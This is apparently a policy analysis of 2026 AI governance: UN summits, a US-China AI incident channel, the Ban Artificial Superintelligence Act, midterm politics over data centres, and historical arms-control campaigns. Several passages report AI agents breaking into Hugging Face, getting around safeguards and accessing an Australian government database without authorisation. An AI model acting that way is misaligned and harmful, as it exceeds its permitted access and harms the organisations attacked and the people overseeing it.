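These requests partly changed what states were demanding. In September, most attention was on restraining a few companies. At Bridgetown, poorer countries wanted enough chips, money and expertise to use and test AI themselves. The two aims can support each other, since a government with its own computing power can check whether a system works safely in local languages and conditions. But a country could receive all the chips it asked for without gaining any influence over how companies in California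 or China train their most powerful models.

The September appeal had already mentioned unequal access to AI, so this was a change of emphasis. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded the appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres tried to combine the two concerns by asking states to start work on his risk management framework and warning that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as allAfrica reported. Fear of catastrophe had helped bring governments together, but many had other reasons for wanting an agreement.

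In the same month, Amodei published a sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He reported that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and that a White House agreement with AI companies advocated similar steps. Most of the essay is about five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of AI technology, but he now concentrated on legislation, which governments can pass without an international agreement.

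The table compares what people asked for during the autumn with what followed.

| Demand | Promised | Created by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting of AI incidents | Quick results, by the Paris signatories | A channel for AI incidents agreed by the United States and China |
| Common tests and standards | A common framework, by the Paris signatories; British efforts in the G20 | No working international system |
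| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Access at Anthropic | Evaluators working with Anthropic |
| A slower pace of development | Voluntary steps by Anthropic | No international limit |
| An international institution able to verify | Nothing beyond the request to explore one | None |
| A UN risk management framework | No commitment by member states | None |
| Computing power and funds for poorer countries | No fixed sums in the reported outcome of Bridgetown | No shared pool |

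Incident reporting was the only international demand that had led to a new arrangement between states, and it covered just two countries. Those two matter most for advanced AI, so a working channel between them could be more useful than a declaration signed by a hundred others. But the arrangement falls well short of what Bengio described to the Council, because other countries would not necessarily learn about an incident that could affect them.

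### Which cause mattered most?

Public alarm, insiders' warnings and the break-in could each have led governments to act, and they also affected one another. The break-in was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, and news coverage of his essay probably worried more of the public. Their effects therefore can't be treated as separate and simply added up, but the order of events and the speakers' own explanations give some idea of what each contributed.

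The Security Council had already been discussing AI for three years when alarm rose in autumn 2026. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal meetings in July 2023 and December 2024, called by Britain and the United States, and another that South Korea was planning for September 2025. At that third meeting, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, warned that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives, according to the UN. A Council debate on AI in September 2026, even one with dramatic language, would therefore have been unsurprising without the alarm. But the subject narrowed from AI in general to the danger of advanced systems that people cannot control.

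Counts of UN speeches also can't show how much the alarm of 2026 increased world leaders' attention to AI, though that attention has clearly grown a lot. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the 2026 General Assembly debate, compared with five in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Global Issues gives a figure of 135 leaders, up from three in 2017, perhaps because it includes other events that week. AI became a normal subject for politicians between 2022 and 2026, and without a count for 2025, nobody can separate that change from the effect of the alarm.

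The break-in largely explains why leaders concentrated on loss of control. It was the subject of the panel's brief, and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal mentions AI systems that got around safeguards and gained access to real systems. Bengio and Delangue also relied on the behaviour of real agents. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. He had signed the appeal two days earlier, and if he already knew about the intrusion, his government had a direct reason to support the appeal.

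The panel's work also suggests that the incident had some effect independently of Amodei's essay. The panel's 40 experts produced a detailed scientific assessment nine days after the essay appeared, so they had probably begun work before then, perhaps soon after METR published its investigation.

Insiders seem to have turned the incident into a political issue. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that technology leaders were saying in stark terms that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. Guterres also said that governments could not ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of AI, and he called for "responsible pacing" ten days after Amodei had used the same word for his plan. Guterres has warned about AI since his first General Assembly speech a decade ago, so the company heads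 did not create his concern, but they may have influenced what he asked for.

The year 2023 is a rough comparison. Company heads and scientists also warned of extinction then, without a comparable incident to point to, and Britain held the first AI safety summit later that year. So warnings from insiders can help get governments talking even without a real break-in. The 2026 incident made it easier to say what the talks should produce, which may be why so many speakers wanted a shared reporting system.

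Public alarm is the hardest of the three to find in what leaders said. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal cited incidents and the warnings of scientists and executives, but not public opinion. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) also attributed the prominence of AI at the General Assembly to incidents and company insiders. But Deccan Chronicle described Amodei's essay as coming amid an "outcry", so people were evidently alarmed before the UN meetings began. Leaders may also prefer to cite scientists even when they are thinking about voters, because an expert warning sounds like a better reason for a treaty than a poll.

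The timing also points to a smaller role for public opinion. Altman's appearance at the Council was announced in the week before it, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Most of the American polls on the September warnings appeared later. Politicians can sense a public mood before pollsters measure it, but the best long-running measure of American worry about AI had hardly moved since 2023. Steady worry cannot explain a sudden burst of diplomacy, though a jump in public attention to AI could. Weekly figures for news coverage and web searches in the countries that signed the appeal would show whether public attention there rose before their leaders acted.

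Public worry does not seem to have decided which governments joined the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. In Pew's 2025 survey, the United States, Brazil and Greece were among the most worried countries, with about half of adults more concerned than excited about AI, but none of their governments was on the first list of signatories. Kenya's government signed, although only 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned. So did Singapore's, although its people are among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. This is a rough comparison, and it doesn't show that public worry had no effect, because leaders sign joint statements for many reasons, including who asks them.

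Public concern may instead have made it safe for leaders to speak. A prime minister who asked for controls on AI in September 2026 ran little risk of angering voters at home, which may be why so many leaders repeated what scientists and executives had told them. The United States government gave the firmest refusal at the UN, even though the country had a worried public, most of the insiders raising the alarm, and the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

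## Can public opinion move Washington and Beijing?

Most of the AI systems that people fear come from the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone can download. Other governments can attach conditions to the AI they buy, but they can't order a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to stop training a model. Even if every country except the United States and China signed a strict treaty, the leading developers could carry on as before.

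The two governments also watch each other. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. A promise from Beijing could therefore do more to change American policy than promises from dozens of other governments.

Neither public can easily push its government towards an international deal on AI. Americans can vote out a president's party but seldom do so over a treaty, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. Lundgren and Tallberg also didn't find a preference for international rules in either country.

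### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September, the day the UN Security Council met on AI. According to Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), they define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that met only the second condition would therefore be permanently banned even if it were not smarter than people.

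Companies would also have to stop developing the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, they would need the department's approval before releasing a system. Individual offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and offending companies would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

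The bill's international clause would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. China, however, wants the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips, so tightening them could make an agreement harder to reach, while offering to relax them could help secure one.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. American companies would have to pause as soon as the bill became law, but agreements with other countries could take years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, objected that the ban would hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. A pause at home might persuade China that the United States was serious, but it would also give China what it most wants from a deal, an American slowdown, before negotiations had started. Congress could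 avoid this by making a long pause conditional on China pausing too, though in the meantime Americans would have no protection from their own companies' systems.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The article neither names a sponsor nor quotes the question, so readers can't check whether the sponsor or the wording biased the result. The poll also asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so voters couldn't support only one of them.

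Data for Progress released the poll on 9 September, a day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The pollsters must have done nearly all their interviews before he resigned, so his resignation can't explain the result. But news of the Hugging Face break-in had been circulating for weeks and could have influenced it.

Other polls suggest that support for a ban is real but a little lower. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. It found that 58% opposed letting companies build it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The CBS News finding that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it is consistent with support for the bill,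 since a person can want today's AI to develop slowly and superintelligence never to exist. But when the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban in June, they preferred the standards by three to one. The 68% shows that a politician could back the bill without alienating most voters, but many of those voters would probably accept something weaker than a ban.

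Few leading politicians took up the idea. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause. After the September warnings they moved quickly, but towards milder rules. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

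### Data centres and the midterms

Voters had more success with data centres. In the November 2026 elections, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centres helped them in important races.

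Politicians had started changing their positions months earlier. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted for years. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, revoked tax breaks for data centres. Public opinion moved these politicians on an issue where voters could see the building and knew which official could refuse the permit. In a summer survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, 31% strongly, and 21% supported one.

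The Democratic victory is not good evidence of voters' views on AI. AI was not among their top issues in Gallup's October poll, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Many people also object to data centres because of the noise or the effect on electricity prices, rather than because they fear superintelligence.

Some candidates linked voters' worries about data centres to the dangers of advanced AI. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, campaigned on those worries and also warned of bioweapons and rogue AI hackers. He wanted to pause both data centre construction and the development of AI models. But he named the federal government as the one institution that could intervene.

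Local opposition to data centres could slow the development of advanced AI without a treaty, because developers need them to train their models. The effect would be limited if developers built in friendlier states or abroad, and American ballot measures cannot restrain Chinese companies.

### What the AI money was for

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

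Nearly all the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which is unrelated to the British research firm of that name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related non-profit group on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

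The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, over two-fifths of it on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had helped write a state law on AI safety. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost despite the larger spending in his favor, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

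After that, the networks mostly stayed away from close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge's sources took as a sign that the industry knew how unpopular AI had become. One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the AI networks had put so little into such races that most of the money must have come from the crypto industry.

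An expensive campaign can fail and still frighten politicians who don't want to be the next target. But the two donor networks disagreed about how strict American rules should be and whether Congress should override the states. Neither made an international agreement its cause, and even the money for stronger safeguards came largely from an AI company rather than from worried members of the public.

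### An accord on self-policing

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The signatories included Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI, which makes it the clearest case of the Trump administration responding to those fears.

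The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the findings. These steps are voluntary, although according to the text "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but nobody had explained how the accord would be enforced, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

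Companies have some reason to police one another, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. But wanting to avoid those laws could also tempt them to keep quiet about a rival's problems. An auditor may hesitate to give bad news to a company that can replace it, and a board answers to shareholders. These checks are better than none, but a government inspector with legal powers would be harder to ignore.

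Voters had asked for more. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, most wanted safety reviews to be required, not voluntary. Ortutay and Sanders report that in a poll that ended the day before the signing, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Public fear seems to have been strong enough to make the White House respond but not to determine how, and Trump chose the response that burdened the companies least.

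### Why the pressure stayed at home

Almost everything American voters achieved in 2026 concerned local or national rules. One reason is that the parties agree on those much more than on working with other countries. Balara reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. But voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. So a Republican president who refuses a global agreement is doing what most of his party's voters want.

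American institutions also direct public pressure towards domestic rules. A town can block a data centre and a state can pass a safety law without federal approval, but only the president can negotiate with China for the United States. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 can hold hearings and pass bills, which Trump can veto, but these powers do not give them a place in the talks.

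Public opinion could still have some indirect influence on foreign policy. If Congress imposed strict rules on American developers, those companies would want their Chinese competitors to face the same rules, and so would politicians who worry about losing the race. Domestic regulation could then create demand for international governance among people who had opposed both. So far, Congress has passed no such rules.

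### Public opinion in China

The Chinese Communist Party faces no competitive elections, but it fears unrest and watches closely for signs of it. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested how this fear affects local officials by sending online requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments. Officials were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to organise others or to complain to higher authorities. Writers who presented themselves as loyal party members got no such advantage.

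Public anger has also come before changes in national policy. In late 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid controls, and the government abandoned most of them within weeks, though it was also under pressure from the cost of the controls and the spread of the virus. In a case involving AI, a 2020 magazine article caused wide outrage by describing how algorithms pushed food delivery riders to take risks. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to protect the rights of such workers.

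Citizens can therefore influence Chinese policy, but it is hard for them to do so through the organised campaigns that carry public concern to governments elsewhere. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but deleted posts that might lead people to act together. A Chinese citizen may be able to write that AI is dangerous, but starting a movement to demand a treaty would be far riskier. Scientists who advise the government probably have a better chance of raising the subject.

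Surveys in China can show which policies people prefer when the government could accept any of the options. The conjoint experiment was fairly well suited to this because respondents chose between plausible proposals and didn't have to criticise anyone. Surveys cannot show how many people would protest if the government ignored those preferences, which is what China's leaders care about.

The results of the experiment suggest that public opinion leaves the Chinese government fairly free to choose its AI policy. Strict domestic rules would be popular, and the preference for national over international rules was mild enough that leaders could still sign an agreement they could present as protecting China's sovereignty. Public opinion may limit the government's choices much more if AI causes large job losses. But unemployed workers would want jobs and support from their own government, which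 a treaty on superintelligence would not provide.

### How Beijing presents its support for the UN

China's leaders have said since well before the alarm of 2026 that the UN should lead on AI governance. Their Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on an international AI institution. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

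China directs its proposals for governing AI mainly at foreign governments. It promises poorer countries access to AI and an equal voice, and opposes exclusive groups of states. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) says China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports.

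UN-led governance suits the Chinese government for reasons that have little to do with public fear of AI. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and China has a veto in the Security Council. China's version of global governance also leaves each state free to decide how to develop AI, so Chinese citizens who prefer national rules have little reason to object.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks

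In September, the same week that Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

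Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The governments promise a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that outperform humans.

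A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick call from Washington could stop them, if they believed it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after their leaders had been unable to communicate quickly during the Cuban missile crisis. But neither statement defines what counts as an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and a government may be reluctant to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system.

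The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China repeated in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

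### Public fear or security interests?

There is some evidence that the two leaders were responding to public fear. They announced the channel after weeks of warnings and polls showing public concern in the United States, and four days later Trump met the company heads about Americans' fears. His language also softened. In September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). By the Shenzhen talks, after his party had lost Congress, he was speaking of guardrails shared with China.

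The two governments' handling of the channel does not fit this explanation well. Trump went on dismissing voters' fears while Bessent negotiated, whereas a president who wanted to reassure them would have boasted about the channel. The White House announced it together with coal purchases, lower tariffs and two pandas for an American zoo, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). American fear also can't directly explain why Xi agreed. He faced no visible public alarm at home, and he had other things to gain, such as looser chip controls and a reputation for being more responsible than Trump.

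Security interests explain both governments' behaviour more easily than public opinion does. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but not jobs, children or voters' other concerns. In November 2024, when there was no public outcry comparable to that of 2026, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks, the same idea extends to other military decisions.

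Long-standing interests alone don't explain why the channel came in September 2026. The Hugging Face break-in probably helps explain the timing, because it showed both governments that AI agents could attack outsiders without anyone ordering them to. Xi's state visit then gave officials a deadline for announcing something. Neither event required public fear to influence the governments, but the break-in also frightened the public, so its direct effect on the governments is hard to separate from the effect of that fear.

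Public opinion more likely affected how far Trump could go. Many of his supporters want to stay ahead of China and prefer the United States to act independently, so a joint slowdown would have been risky for him. An incident channel doesn't slow American companies or require inspections, so it offends few of those voters while offering something to those who worry about AI. The Shenzhen "guardrails" will be a harder test if officials write them down, because any limits strict enough to matter would also bind American companies.

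## What did public pressure achieve in earlier campaigns?

Five earlier campaigns had aims similar to those of today's AI campaigners: international control of atomic energy in 1946, the American nuclear freeze of the 1980s, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the 1997 landmine treaty and the effort since 2013 to regulate autonomous weapons. They differ in how much the public knew, what it asked for, what states adopted and how long that took. Each result also has explanations other than public pressure.

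### International control of atomic energy, 1946

Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, nearly every American adult had heard of the atomic bomb. Scientists who had helped build it founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. They told Congress and the public that there was no defence against the bomb, that other countries would soon have it, and that only international control could therefore prevent an arms race.

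The public accepted that the atomic bomb was dangerous more readily than it accepted international control as the remedy. In a Gallup poll of August 1945, about seven in ten Americans wanted the United States to keep control of the bomb, while about one in seven wanted to hand control to the UN Security Council.

American officials still drew up an ambitious plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant under national control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working.

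The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

The scientists did much better at home. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission instead. The same law stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, even Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

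Historians disagree about whether the United States offered terms that no rival could accept, or whether Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would have refused any terms. More alarm among Americans probably wouldn't have changed the result, because Soviet citizens had no say and frightened Americans mostly wanted to keep the bomb.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. People could understand the idea without knowing anything about missiles, and neither country would have to disarm first. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. That November, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it.

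Support depended on the rival country, as it does in polls on AI. In a New York Times/CBS News poll of May 1982, 72% of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union stronger.

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a nuclear freeze. The US House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of one in May 1983, but President Ronald Reagan opposed it, kept building missiles, and won 49 of 50 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze. In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors to verify compliance. The freeze campaign had not asked for the destruction of a whole class of weapons, as the treaty required, but the treaty still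 let both countries build other kinds.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters in America and Europe much of the credit for the change in American policy, and the timing offers some support for his view. Reagan came to office as a critic of arms control. In November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, he proposed eliminating medium-range missiles, and he began talks on long-range weapons in the same month as the New York march. His language also changed, and in April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

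Sceptics reply that some of Reagan's officials liked the 1981 proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it. The Soviet Union did refuse it, and left the talks in late 1983. The two sides agreed only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the freeze campaign had already faded. Reagan also personally disliked nuclear weapons, and his supporters credit his military build-up with bringing Moscow back to the talks.

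Both accounts can be partly right. Protest probably led Reagan to start talks and make an offer earlier than he otherwise would have, but it didn't decide the terms. He made the offer partly to calm the public, and it was available when a Soviet leader later wanted to accept it.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later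 strengthened the treaty to phase out these gases completely.

The American public was more active in the 1970s than when diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol, but its earlier pressure had led to a national ban that changed what American companies wanted. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had lost its spray can market at home, while its European competitors still had theirs. In 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

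DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, but they would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. The company had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and increased it again when regulation looked likely. The prospect of a treaty made it worthwhile to develop substitutes, which in turn made the treaty easier to accept.

It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs, so governments could track production through company records. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which made it expensive to stay out. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from avoiding skin cancer, would far exceed the costs. The Reagan administration therefore had good reasons to lead the negotiations even without strong public pressure.

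### The landmine treaty

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to call for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which go on killing farmers and children long after a war ends. Campaigners showed the public photographs of people who had lost limbs. In January 1997, Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of the international press.

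Governments first dealt with anti-personnel landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996, they agreed on restrictions that campaigners considered far too weak. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a full ban. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers then negotiated a text with whichever states were willing. In December 1997, five years after the campaign began, 122 states signed it.

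The United States wanted the treaty banning landmines to make an exception for mines in Korea. The other negotiators refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty, as did Russia and China. The treaty could still do a lot of good without them, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own people whatever other countries do. Most of the states that signed also had other weapons that could do the same job, and thought a large land war unlikely.

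Middle powers created the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, without the strongest military states. After Russia, one of those states, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some treaty members felt threatened and no longer wanted to keep the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

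In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The coalition wanted to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, before armies began to use them widely. Jody Williams, one of the campaign's founders, had shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, which began after mines had already injured huge numbers of people.

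Public opinion favored the campaign against fully autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports a survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018, in which 61% opposed the use of these weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were not sure. Two-thirds of the opponents thought machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% worried that nobody would be accountable. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) again put opposition at 61%, this time across 28 countries. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents.

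Human Rights Watch commissioned both surveys for the campaign, but the question was reasonably neutral. People were told what the weapons were and how they differed from drones with human operators, then asked how they felt about their use. They were not asked about a treaty or how much the issue mattered to them. In ten of the 26 countries in the 2018 survey, including China, India and Russia, the samples represented richer and better connected people, not the whole population.

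Pollsters who did ask about a treaty also found large majorities in favor. Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that almost three in four respondents in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for one. It was released on the day a diplomatic meeting on the subject began. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 94% of Britons supported a treaty to control AI weapons in a survey for the Future of Life Institute. That figure may be so high because "control" could mean almost anything.

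The strongest evidence comes from *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Researchers gave 1,202 American adults a briefing and arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of autonomous weapons, all checked by experts from each side. Majorities of 60 to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies that used the weapons. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was nearly equal among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%), but seven points lower overall than in 2024. People can evidently support a demanding agreement on military AI after considering its main drawback. The respondents came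 from panels that anyone can join, and the researchers did not report whether the issue would affect their votes.

### From UN votes to the Geneva decision

Most governments also supported the campaign's general aim. The table shows the results of four UN votes. The first and third results come from the UN General Assembly records *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the second from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, and the fourth from Løvold.

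| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee (disarmament), October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

These resolutions are not binding, and the vote totals don't show that the United States changed sides. It voted for the 2023 resolution, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), but joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in voting against the one of October 2026. The later resolution went further, calling on states to move to negotiations. Even so, the American government became less willing to cooperate while about three-quarters of Americans still favoured a treaty.

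States have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention whose members had failed to ban landmines. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames the lack of progress on the convention's consensus rule. At a meeting in November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States refused to support treaty negotiations. Amnesty International USA pointed out that most survey respondents in Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed the weapons.

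In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At a larger conference that began on 16 November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules. The UN secretary-general, the pope, the Red Cross and around 100 countries wanted such rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

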